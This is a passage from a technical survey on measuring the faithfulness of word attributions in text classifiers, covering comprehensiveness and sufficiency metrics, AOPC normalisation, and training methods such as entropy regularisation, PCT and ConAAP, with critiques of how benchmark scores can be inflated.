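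The most likely proposal is often the original word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.99 and any other word in that position would lower it to zero. The average confidence, weighted by BERT's probabilities, is still 0.9997 × 0.99 = 0.9897, so "hot" seems to have almost no influence. The scores of such predictable words stayed near zero even after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

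The way a test removes words can also determine which attribution method scores best. The table gives the area under the confidence curve as the researchers removed the top-ranked words from film-review sentences (SST-2) and from a version of SNLI with human explanations (e-SNLI). Lower is better.

| Data | How the test removes words | Leave-one-out by deletion | Input marginalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
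| SST-2 | Deletes them | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| SST-2 | Replaces them using BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| e-SNLI | Replaces them using BERT | 0.333 | 0.282 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. Occlusion's advantage on the review about the greatest movies therefore also appears across whole datasets.

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by applying each to the same randomly chosen words and recording how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with mask tokens and with a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed words. Deletion, which Zhan and colleagues use, was up to 4.72 percentage points worse than the attention setting for RoBERTa on SST-2. Averaging over plausible replacements was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues treat lower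 accuracy as a sign that the text is more unfamiliar, but a fluent replacement can also lower accuracy by introducing false evidence. For example, if "dull" replaces "brilliant", the prediction should change.

### Training on damaged text

Retraining has given mixed evidence on text. *Double Trouble* removed the 10% of words that leave-one-out ranked highest from SST-2 sentences and trained new classifiers on what remained. Their accuracy was 74.59%, compared with 92.66% for the original classifier. The remaining words evidently could not replace all the lost information, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the effect of deletion in short reviews. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) used a version of the retraining test that ranks the words again after each round of masking and retraining. Across eight datasets, an attribution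 method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the scores that retraining produces, which presumably matters more for images than for words. Retraining also takes a lot of compute and, as Hooker and colleagues concede, evaluates a different model from the one that produced the ranking. A researcher who wants to know whether a deployed classifier depends on "amazing" learns little from a new classifier trained without that word.

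Hase and colleagues instead trained the classifier on damaged text from the start. Each training batch contained the original texts and a copy of each with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens left, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points and raised it on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. It also changed the faithfulness scores. The table shows comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for BERT with words ranked by LIME.

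| Data | Ordinary training | Training that includes damaged text |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| BoolQ | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.60 | 33.97 |
| FEVER | 33.86 | 22.06 |
| MultiRC | 39.75 | 28.57 |

Comprehensiveness fell by between 8% and 35% of its original value. Hase and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar text, which makes it easier to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. Another possible cause is that the new models, which learned to find the correct label from as little as 5% of a text, became better at using the evidence that remains when the top-ranked words are removed. The decline is therefore more like an upper limit on the effect of unfamiliarity than a measurement of it.

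In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) extended this approach to every level of masking. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets, leaving half of each batch intact and masking between 0% and 100% of the tokens in the rest. Accuracy on intact texts did not fall, although some models needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. When every token was masked, an ordinary RoBERTa classifier did worse than always guessing the most common class. The new models did about as well as that guess, which is reasonable when the text contains no information.

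Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the masked texts had become familiar to the network. For each test text, they compared the network's internal vectors with those for randomly masked texts and calculated how surprising the difference was. After the new training, texts masked according to an attribution method passed this test consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. They acknowledge that passing the test cannot prove that a text is familiar.

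With unfamiliarity under better control, the attribution method still made a large difference. Each ranking's score on SST-2 measures how much faster accuracy fell than with random masking, where 0 means no better than random and 100 means an immediate fall to the accuracy on fully masked text. Gradient length scored 40. Leave-one-out scored 55 when the sign of each word's attribution was ignored and 171 when it was used. Signed rankings can exceed 100 because they can push the model towards the wrong label. The signed product of embedding and gradient scored −12, worse than random. Zhan and colleagues used gradient length without a sign, so a better ranking might well have revealed larger gaps than they report.

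The 2023 method is the best available solution to the problem of unfamiliar text, but researchers must apply it before they measure the gap. It therefore cannot show how much of the 0.02 or 0.03 gap in an ordinary BERT classifier comes from unfamiliarity.

### Influence near certainty

Wide margins hide the influence of words and also make the gap depend on the scale of the raw scores (logits). Suppose a review has a margin of 6, of which the top-ranked word contributes 2 and the bottom-ranked word 0.5. Temperature scaling might then divide all the logits by 3.

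| Text | Margin | Confidence | Margin after dividing by 3 | Confidence after dividing by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Without the top word | 4 | 0.982 | 1.33 | 0.791 |
| Without the bottom word | 5.5 | 0.996 | 1.83 | 0.862 |

Deleting the top word lowers confidence by 0.016 in the original model and by 0.089 in the rescaled one. Deleting the bottom word lowers it by 0.002 and 0.019, respectively. Rescaling therefore widens the gap about fivefold, from 0.014 to 0.071, without changing any prediction, the ranking of the words or the removal counts.

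For a small change $\Delta m$ in the margin, the fall in confidence is approximately

$$f(1-f)\,\Delta m$$

where $f$ is the original confidence. The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.029 at BERT's average confidence on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews (0.97) and 0.141 at the TextCNN's (0.83). The same small change in margin would therefore have about five times as much effect in the TextCNN. Averages hide a lot of variation between reviews, but BERT's gap of 0.03 could easily reflect larger changes in the margin than the TextCNN's gap of 0.04.

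The log-odds, $\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$, undo the compression. With two classes they equal the margin, so the top word has an influence of 2 and the bottom word 0.5. Shanklin and colleagues allow either a probability or a logit in their definitions of the faithfulness measures, and *Double Trouble* uses log-odds for its attribution scores. However, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses the name log-odds for a difference between log-probabilities. In the example above, that difference is 0.016 for the top word in the original model and 0.107 in the rescaled one, so it has the same problem as confidence.

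True log-odds still depend on the scale of the raw scores, so dividing the scores by 3 also divides a word's measured influence by 3. With two classes, dividing each fall in log-odds by the margin of the intact text removes this dependence, and the top word then accounts for a third of the margin in both models. The ratio becomes unstable when the margin is close to zero, so it suits confident predictions better than uncertain ones.

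Falls in confidence are still worth reporting because users see the confidence. If a classifier still gives its answer with 98% confidence after every word supporting that answer is removed, that is a problem for users, even if the margin has fallen a long way. The margin is better for judging whether the ranking found words that affect the model's output.

### Different limits for different models

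The highest and lowest AOPC that any ranking could achieve also vary between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with small models of four features, which can stand for four words. Two of the models add up fixed contributions. In one, the words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to an output of 1. Deleting the words one by one, starting with the largest contribution, causes total falls of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. Deleting them in the reverse order causes total falls of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0, an average of 0.50. The second model depends mostly on one word.

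| Model | AOPC comprehensiveness | AOPC sufficiency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Contributions of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Pairs in which either word is enough | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.275 |
| Pairs in which both words are necessary | 0.925 | 0.65 | 0.275 |

The ranking is perfect for the first two models, yet the gap is more than twice as large in the second. For the last two, Edin and colleagues searched every deletion order for the best scores. In these models, one pair of words contributes 0.7 and the other 0.3. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are much higher when both words of a pair are necessary, but the gap between them is the same. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness therefore removes the effect of how the words interact in this example, but not the effect of how many words the model uses.

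The limits also differ between real models. Edin and colleagues tried every deletion order for short Yelp reviews. The highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

They propose rescaling each score between its limits:

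$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}$$

Testing every order is impractical for long texts, but beam search can approximate the limits. Following five orders at once was enough for most datasets, and took about a minute for a text of 100 tokens on a powerful graphics processor. AG News required 1,000 orders, perhaps because several words must be removed together before the prediction changes.

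The next table shows how much normalisation changed the rankings of models and of attribution methods. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the ranking stays the same and near 0 if the old and new rankings are unrelated.

| Data | Models, comp. | Models, suff. | Methods, comp. | Methods, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
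| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly preserved the ranking of attribution methods but often changed the ranking of models. Sufficiency on SNLI is an exception, as the order of the models did not change. Some differences between models remained after normalisation. On the longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method achieved a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and only 0.44 for a RoBERTa model.

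Applied to the gap, the formula leads to a complication. The lower limit cancels out, which leaves

$$\text{normalised gap}=\frac{\text{AOPC}_{\text{comp}}-\text{AOPC}_{\text{suff}}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}$$

Both additive models then score exactly 1, because their rankings are perfect. The normalised gap measures how well the ranking sorts the words, but it no longer shows that one model relies mostly on a single word while the other uses all four. Edin and colleagues recommend a separate measure of how a model's reliance is spread across words. The unnormalised values and the two limits are still needed to tell whether a model treats important and unimportant words very differently.

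The limits would also help explain a small gap. Hase and colleagues used a search that tries many sets of words and keeps improving the best ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it found words whose removal lowered an ordinary BERT model's confidence by an average of 73 points. Removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered it by only 17. A researcher who used only integrated gradients might have concluded that no words mattered much to the model.

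### Two baselines from one group

Gaps can differ even between models that are meant to be alike. Zhan and colleagues measured the AOPC difference in normally trained models in two 2023 papers, one on pathology and one on word-substitution attacks. In both, they ranked the words by gradient length, deleted up to 40% of them and averaged over five training runs.

| Data | Model | Gap in the pathology paper | Gap in the attack paper |
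|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.050 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextCNN | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.03 | 0.046 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.064 |
| IMDB | TextCNN | 0.05 | 0.083 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.02 | 0.036 |

The gap is larger in the attack paper in all six cases. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, comprehensiveness is almost the same in both papers (0.06 and 0.064), but sufficiency is 0.03 in the pathology paper and 0.018 in the attack paper. Rounding cannot explain the attack paper's larger gap of 0.046, since values that round to 0.06 and 0.03 differ by at most 0.04. The set-ups differ in batch size (64 texts in the pathology paper and 32 in the attack paper) and in the usual learning rates for the LSTM and TextCNN. BERT's accuracy is nearly the same in both (86.40% and 86.12%).

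These differences of 0.010 to 0.033 arose without any attempt to change the gap. If BERT's gap rose from 0.03 to 0.046 under a new training method, readers would therefore need a baseline from the same experiment and the results of the individual runs before crediting the method.

### Higher scores for the same explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised the scores without improving any explanation. Goodhart's law is that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Because shortened texts are easy to recognise, they could train a second BERT model to detect whether an input was an intact text, the important words alone, or a text without its important words. The system sent intact texts to the original classifier. It reported complete confidence in the detected label when only the important words were present,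 and zero confidence in that label when they were missing.

On the film reviews in *ERASER*, with the top 10% of tokens as the important words, comprehensiveness changed as follows.

| Ranking | Original classifier | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Adding the detector changed neither the overall score for predictions on intact reviews, which stayed at 92.4, nor the explanations of those reviews. Even random words scored higher with the detector than LIME did without it.

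The AOPC difference should be harder to raise with a random ranking. In the experiment of Hsia and colleagues, the important words alone made up 10% of a text and the rest made up 90%, so a detector could tell the two apart by length alone. The AOPC difference compares texts of equal length. If the ranking is random, a detector has no way to distinguish a text without its "top" words from one without its "bottom" words. With a real ranking, the two texts would be missing different kinds of words, and the trick could still work.

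A classifier could learn to act like such a detector if its training includes shortened texts. It might become less confident whenever a text seems to be missing its important words, without relying on those words any more than before in intact texts. One check is to choose the words with a different attribution method and remove them in a way that was not used in training, such as replacing them with mask tokens instead of deleting them.

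Using a separate model as the evaluator does not solve the problem. EVAL-X, an earlier proposal, trains such a model on randomly masked texts and measures how well it predicts the label from an explanation alone. Hsia and colleagues raised its scores with explanations that encode the label. An explainer could, for instance, select a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one.

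Later work has not settled on a replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a measure that checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, but any method that guarantees this passes automatically. *Explanation Bias is a Product* notes that researchers have rarely studied how comprehensiveness and sufficiency behave for poorly performing models, which may have no specific signals to detect.

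### Which comparisons are sound

The safest use of the gap is to compare attribution methods on one trained model, with the same texts and the same way of removing words. The model's confidence and its limits are then the same for every method. The comparison should include a random ranking, and no method should have the advantage of removing words the same way the test does. So if the comparison includes leave-one-out, a second test with another kind of removal is necessary.

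One can also ask whether a single model's gap is reliably above zero, the expected value for a random ranking. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because the ranking may be poor or the model may be nearly certain of everything.

Comparing the size of the gap between architectures is not sound without also measuring the changes in margin and the limits of each model. On AG News, the normally trained TextCNN has a gap of 0.08 and BERT has a gap of 0.02, but this does not establish that BERT distinguishes less between important and unimportant words. Gaps from different papers are even less comparable.

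A comparison of the same architecture before and after a change in training falls between these cases. It needs a baseline trained in the same experiment and the spread between runs. It should report both margins and confidence, along with the limits of each model, since Edin and colleagues warn that these limits can differ even between copies trained with different random seeds. If the new training used shortened texts, the removal test should damage texts in a way that the training did not.

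## Can training make important words matter more?

If the problem lies in the model rather than the attribution method, different training should help. Feng and colleagues trained models to be unsure about meaningless remnants of texts. Zhan and colleagues later trained models to represent a text differently depending on whether its top-ranked or bottom-ranked words were removed. In removal tests, the later methods clearly increase the influence of top-ranked words but do little to reduce the influence of bottom-ranked words. Much of the gain may depend on how closely the tests resemble the training.

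### Training models to doubt the remnants

Entropy regularisation starts from a model that has already learned its task. Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on all the training examples and collected the shortest remnants. They then continued training to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\log f(y\mid x)+\lambda\sum_{\tilde x}H\big(f(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big)$$

The first sum covers the intact examples and rewards correct answers, as in ordinary training. The second covers the remnants $\tilde x$. The entropy $H = -\sum_y p_y\ln p_y$ is high when the model spreads its probability evenly over the labels. With two labels, it is 0.69 if each gets 50% and 0.06 if one gets 99%. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second sum.

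The table shows results before and after this extra training. For the last two columns, Feng and colleagues repeated their crowd-worker experiments on the new remnants. The human results for SNLI are averages over its three classes. All figures except the word counts are percentages or F1 scores.

| Task | Model accuracy | Words left | Human accuracy | Preferred to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41 → 78.03 | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 | 53.70 → 62.75 |
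| SNLI | 85.71 → 85.72 | 1.50 → 2.20 | 46.97 → 48.92 | 47.61 → 55.49 |
| VQA | 61.61 → 61.54 | 2.30 → 2.87 | 40.60 → 51.85 | 61.60 → 61.88 |

Before this training, the question about Tesla and Astor's money shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its answer to that shortened question was 0.91. After it, the question shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", and the confidence was 0.52. The hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" shrank to "dancing" before the training and to "two man dancing" after it. The longer version at least contains a reason to predict a contradiction, since the premise mentions a man and a woman.

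People did much better on the new SQuAD remnants, though still far worse than on full questions (80.58). On SNLI, their accuracy rose by only two points, and on neutral pairs it fell slightly. Longer remnants are easier to understand whichever words they contain, so the comparison with random remnants of the same length is more informative. By that comparison, the new training improved the remnants on SQuAD and SNLI but made no difference on VQA.

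Feng and colleagues also trained models to be unsure about texts shortened at random to the same lengths as the remnants. This training did not lengthen the remnants or improve accuracy, so it matters which words are deleted.

This objective does not involve deleting top-ranked words, so it may not widen the gap between important and unimportant words. When Zhan and colleagues used it as a baseline in 2023, the average AOPC difference over three models and three datasets rose only from 0.040 to 0.046. The difference changed by 0.01 or less in six of the nine model-dataset pairs. It rose from 0.02 to 0.09 for BERT on IMDB and fell from 0.04 to −0.05 for the LSTM on the same dataset.

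This baseline may be weaker than the original method. Feng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001 for SQuAD and SNLI, but they alternated between training on the two sums, with a separate Adam optimiser for each. Adam scales its steps to the usual size of the gradients, so a small $\lambda$ reduces the entropy term's influence much less than the formula suggests. Zhan and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.001 but wrote the objective as a single loss. If they also used a single optimiser, the entropy term would have had very little weight.

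### Independent tests of entropy regularisation

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, applied the same idea to RoBERTa with a $\lambda$ of 0.1. They damaged texts in nine ways, such as shuffling the words or deleting the half with the lowest gradient scores. With that half deleted, an ordinary RoBERTa model kept its original label for 82.5% of SST-2 sentences, with an average confidence of 99.3%. After entropy regularisation on all nine kinds of damage, the model kept its original label for an average of about 35% of damaged texts. Chance is 33% with three classes and 50% with two. Accuracy on intact examples from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but more varied, fell from 87.31% to 86.11%.

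They also tried three standard calibration methods, including temperature scaling. All three brought confidence closer to accuracy on intact MNLI texts, but the model kept its labels on damaged texts about as often as before. This supports the view that good calibration on whole sentences doesn't carry over to fragments.

A simpler remedy worked at least as well. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" class and trained the model to assign damaged texts to it, which in effect lets the model refuse to classify them. The model then recognised 97% of damaged MNLI inputs and 96% of damaged SST-2 sentences. Its accuracy on intact texts fell from 87.31% to 85.44% on MNLI and from 94.04% to 92.78% on SST-2.

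This ability did not transfer well to texts with deleted words. A model trained to reject shuffled texts detected only 33% of texts with deleted words. A model trained on texts with deleted words detected 95% of them and 94% of shuffled texts. Training a model to reject shortened texts therefore seems to require shortened texts in the training data.

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness Under Text Deletion Interventions*, tested entropy regularisation against a stricter standard. They required that deleting any combination of words from the premise should not increase the model's confidence in its prediction. Their model was a small attention network for SNLI and MNLI. For a fifth of SNLI test examples, they could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the ordinary model's confidence.

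A premise of 20 words has about a million possible deletions, too many to test for every example. Welbl and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation, which calculates, layer by layer, lower and upper limits on each number inside the network under any deletion. If the upper limit on confidence was no higher than the confidence on the intact text, this proved that the example met the standard. The limits are looser than necessary, so the method can fail to prove that an example meets the standard even when it does.

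They also turned this upper limit into a training penalty and tried training on the worst deletions that beam search could find. The table shows the SNLI results in per cent. The last three columns count only examples that the model classified correctly. The final column covers texts of up to 12 tokens, for which Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion.

| Training | Accuracy | Proven to meet the standard | No violation found by beam search | Met the standard on short texts |
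|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.22 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 5.13 |
| Entropy regularisation | 77.32 | 5.82 | 6.28 | 8.90 |
| Beam-search deletions | 76.09 | 5.48 | 23.76 | 31.90 |
| Interval bounds | 75.51 | 18.36 | 19.26 | 20.68 |

Entropy regularisation helped only slightly. Training on beam-search deletions did best when beam search was also the test. An exhaustive check on short texts confirms that improvement, so it is not just an artefact of using the same search for training and testing. The improvement did not carry over to the longer premises in MNLI, where the share of examples without a violation under beam search fell from 8.77% to 7.44%. Training with interval bounds increased the share of MNLI examples proven to have no violation from 7.77% to 17.44%, but accuracy dropped from 60.00% to 44.95%.

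The standard would be less suitable for film reviews, because deleting "revelatory" from a review that begins "flat, but" should make a model more confident that the review is unfavourable. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge a similar exception for words like "somewhat", which they say are very rare in their data.

### Pathological Contrastive Training

Pathological Contrastive Training (PCT), a 2022 method by Zhan and colleagues, changes the sentence vectors instead of the probabilities. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls the vectors of some texts together and pushes others apart.

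For every text in a training batch, PCT ranks the words by gradient attribution and builds two sets. One contains the intact text and versions with the lowest-ranked words deleted one after another. The other contains versions with the highest-ranked words deleted. At the usual cut-off of 10%, a 20-word review gives three texts in the first set (intact, one word deleted, two words deleted) and two in the second. For a text $x$ in a set $A$, the contrastive loss is

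$$L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{x'\in A,\;x'\neq x}\exp\big(\cos(r(x),r(x'))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x'\notin A}\exp\big(\cos(r(x),r(x'))/\tau\big)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two sentence vectors point in the same direction. The loss is low when $x$ is similar to the texts in its own set and different from all the others. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the most similar texts dominate each sum. At the usual value of 0.7, a text with a similarity of 0.9 counts 1.8 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.5. The full objective adds $\alpha L_{\text{con}}$ to the ordinary classification loss.

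Zhan and colleagues tested PCT on four models and three datasets. The average gap between comprehensiveness and sufficiency was under 0.02 with ordinary training, 0.019 with entropy regularisation and 0.067 with PCT. PCT also raised the average difference in removal counts from 3.26 to 4.89. Changes in accuracy ranged from −0.91 to +2.69 points.

The gap widened even though unimportant words also became more influential. Averaged over the twelve cases, comprehensiveness rose from 0.04 to 0.12 and sufficiency from 0.02 to 0.05. Sufficiency rose in eight cases, stayed the same in three and fell in one. The LSTM on AG News had the largest gap, 0.14, but its sufficiency rose from 0.03 to 0.19. Deleting unimportant words from this model's input lowered its confidence more than deleting important words had under ordinary training (0.07). Zhan and colleagues count this as healthy because sufficiency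 is still below comprehensiveness, but someone concerned about reliance on unimportant words would say the model had become worse.

Ablations, which switch off parts of the method, show that each set of versions has roughly the intended effect. With a TextCNN on Rotten Tomatoes, ordinary training gave a comprehensiveness of 0.08 and a sufficiency of 0.04. Using only the versions without unimportant words lowered sufficiency to 0.03. Using only the versions without important words raised comprehensiveness to 0.12, but also raised sufficiency to 0.06. Using both sets gave a comprehensiveness of 0.12 and a sufficiency of 0.04.

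Giving the contrastive loss more weight made both accuracy and the gap worse. When $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 1.2, the TextCNN's accuracy fell from 79.74% to 71.58% and its gap shrank from 0.08 to 0.01. This may be because the loss pushes every review in a batch away from every other, even though about half of them share a label. Too much weight on this loss could separate reviews that the classifier needs to group together.

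### ConAAP and the direction of the boundary

Pushing a shortened text's vector away from the original's lowers the model's confidence only if the vector moves towards the decision boundary. In 2023, Zhan and colleagues tried to control the direction with ConAAP, a method that uses adversarial examples, which are altered texts that the model misclassifies.

To make one, ConAAP goes down the list of important words and deletes a random letter from each until the prediction is wrong. The resulting vector, just across the decision boundary, shows the way towards the other class. ConAAP also makes two shortened versions of each text, one without some of its lowest-ranked words ($x^{\text{pos}}$) and one without some of its highest-ranked words ($x^{\text{neg}}$). In each case it deletes up to half of the words. If $S(a,b)=\exp(\cos(r(a),r(b))/\tau)$, the loss for text $i$ in a batch of $B$ texts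 is

$$L=-\log\frac{S(x_i,x_i^{\text{pos}})+S(x_i^{\text{neg}},x_i^{\text{adv}})}{B\,[S(x_i,x_i^{\text{neg}})+S(x_i,x_i^{\text{adv}})]+\sum_{j\neq i}[S(x_i,x_j)+S(x_i,x_j^{\text{neg}})+S(x_i,x_j^{\text{pos}})]}$$

Training raises the similarities in the numerator and lowers those in the denominator. They have these purposes:

- $S(x_i,x_i^{\text{pos}})$ keeps the text close to the version without unimportant words.
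- $S(x_i^{\text{neg}},x_i^{\text{adv}})$ pulls the version without important words towards the adversarial example, and so towards the boundary.
- $S(x_i,x_i^{\text{neg}})$ pushes the version without important words away from the intact text.
- $S(x_i,x_i^{\text{adv}})$ keeps the adversarial example away from the intact text, so that it continues to mark a direction.
- The sum over $j$ keeps different texts in the batch apart.

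The table compares three kinds of training. ConAAP has the largest value in every case.

| Data | Model | AOPC difference: ordinary | Entropy | ConAAP | UR# − IR#: ordinary | Entropy | ConAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2.15 | 3.02 | 5.42 |
| AG News | TextCNN | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 3.91 | 4.93 | 5.91 |
| AG News | BERT | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 6.98 | 7.75 | 10.68 |
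| Rotten Tomatoes | LSTM | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.73 | 2.86 | 3.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextCNN | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 1.77 | 3.29 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 3.60 | 4.48 | 4.77 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 0.04 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 10.33 | 7.13 | 17.05 |
| IMDB | TextCNN | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 6.01 | 4.19 | 10.67 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 12.42 | 13.66 | 13.85 |

Accuracy on intact texts changed by at most 1.11 points. For BERT, the gap widened almost entirely because removing important words had a larger effect. On Rotten Tomatoes, AOPC comprehensiveness rose from 0.06 to 0.20, while sufficiency fell only from 0.03 to 0.02.

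On the same reviews, the AOPC difference grew sixfold but the difference in removal counts grew by only a third. BERT's label changed after 10.31 deletions from the top instead of 11.42. An ordinary BERT model mostly stayed near certainty or flipped to the other label, whereas the ConAAP model's confidence was spread much more evenly between the extremes. The ConAAP model evidently became less confident about many reviews without changing their labels, which affects the AOPC but not the removal counts. Lower confidence is arguably the right response to a text that has lost some of its evidence.

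After training with ConAAP, removing the word ranked first by gradient attribution from the review "One of the greatest movies ever" lowered BERT's confidence in "positive" from 99.96% to 71.91%, and removing the top two lowered it to 44.64%. Removing the three lowest-ranked words left it at 98.73%. With $K=2$, the gap is between 27 and 31 percentage points whether the ranking comes from gradients, integrated gradients or occlusion, compared with −7 to 9 under ordinary training. This agreement between the methods fits the argument that the model rather than the methods caused the earlier disagreement, but the evidence here comes from only one sentence.

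### Which part of ConAAP does the work?

Zhan and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the loss. One version omits both terms that use the text's own adversarial example, and another also omits the term that pushes the text away from its version without important words. The table shows the AOPC difference.

| Training | BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | Average of nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.040 |
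| ConAAP without both kinds of term | 0.03 | 0.070 |
| ConAAP without the adversarial terms | 0.08 | 0.098 |
| Full ConAAP | 0.18 | 0.138 |

For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, keeping the text close to its version without unimportant words therefore did not help by itself. Dropping the second kind of term increased the difference in removal counts in four of the nine cases, including this one (from 4.15 to 4.40), although Zhan and colleagues write that it reduces the difference further.

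The adversarial terms clearly help, but the ablation doesn't show that they do so by giving a direction, because it removes two terms at once and only one of them pulls the shortened text towards the boundary. For BERT, the usual temperature is also only 0.01, which greatly magnifies small differences in similarity. Suppose the text has a similarity of 0.99 to its version without unimportant words, and the version without important words has a similarity of 0.80 to the adversarial example. The second term in the numerator is then $e^{-19}$ times the first, or about six billionths of it, so it has almost no effect on training. At the temperature of 0.1 used for the LSTM and TextCNN, it would be 15% of the first. Removing the two adversarial terms separately would show which one matters.

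The method for making adversarial examples also has a flaw. If deleting letters never changes the prediction, the algorithm returns the text unchanged. The term meant to pull the version without important words towards the boundary then pulls it back towards the original instead. Zhan and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but they tried other attacks on the model and found that ConAAP still widened the gap.

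### How much of the gain is real?

ConAAP's training closely resembles its test. Training deletes up to half of the words from either end of a gradient ranking, and the AOPC deletes up to 40% from either end of a ranking made by the same method. Ordinary training includes no shortened texts, and entropy regularisation includes only shortened texts that keep their top-ranked words. ConAAP models may therefore act partly like the detector that Hsia and colleagues used to raise comprehensiveness. The example with three ranking methods is a partial check, since training used only one of them, but it still deletes words instead of replacing them with mask tokens.

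Rescaled confidence does not explain ConAAP's results for BERT. Dividing all the raw scores by a constant would have lowered average confidence on intact texts, but that average stayed at 0.97 on Rotten Tomatoes and 0.99 on IMDB. Rescaling is harder to rule out for PCT. DistilBERT's confidence fell from 0.99 or 1.00 to between 0.90 and 0.92 on all three datasets, and deletions can show a larger effect when confidence is less extreme.

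Some of the baselines may come from earlier experiments. For the ordinary LSTM on AG News, the 2022 and 2023 papers report the same accuracy (91.59%), confidence, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and removal counts, even though the 2022 figures are supposed to be averages of three runs and the 2023 figures averages of five. Several other rows also match. If Zhan and colleagues reused old results, they compared ConAAP with models from another experiment for those rows. BERT's rise from 0.03 to 0.18 is much larger than the differences between the group's own baselines, but smaller improvements are harder to judge because neither paper's tables give the spread between runs. The 2023 paper does not compare ConAAP with PCT.

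Researchers also disagree about how a model should treat a text without its unimportant words. ConAAP removes up to half of a text's words, starting with the lowest-ranked, and trains the model to treat the result much like the original. Gupta and colleagues remove the lowest-ranked half and train the model to reject the result. Crowd workers judged 86% of such texts meaningless. PCT's cut-off of 10% avoids most of the conflict, because deleting one or two words from a long review is uncontroversial. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) instead replaces low-gradient words with the preceding high-gradient word, so that irrelevant words end up with gradients close to zero. In a similar test, Gupta and colleagues replaced half of the tokens with important ones, and crowd workers judged all of the resulting texts meaningless.

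More recent work on certified robustness aims instead to guarantee that a prediction will stay the same after a limited number of edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) does this with random deletions, at a rate that depends on the length of the text. The guarantee covers important words as well as unimportant ones, so it favours models whose predictions don't change when either kind is removed.

None of the three papers on entropy regularisation, PCT and ConAAP tests whether people benefit from the resulting explanations. Feng and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the remnants, but not whether a heatmap from the new model helped people predict its answers or notice its mistakes. Zhan and colleagues ran no human studies in either paper.

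The three papers also test their models only on data from the same sources as the training data. PCT and ConAAP take the word ranking from the model itself. If a rumour detector already ranks prepositions at the top, training it to rely more on its top-ranked words could increase its reliance on prepositions and widen the gap. Accuracy on rumours from the same source might not reveal the problem, because prepositions would still be a useful cue there.

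## Does a smaller gap make a classifier harder to attack?

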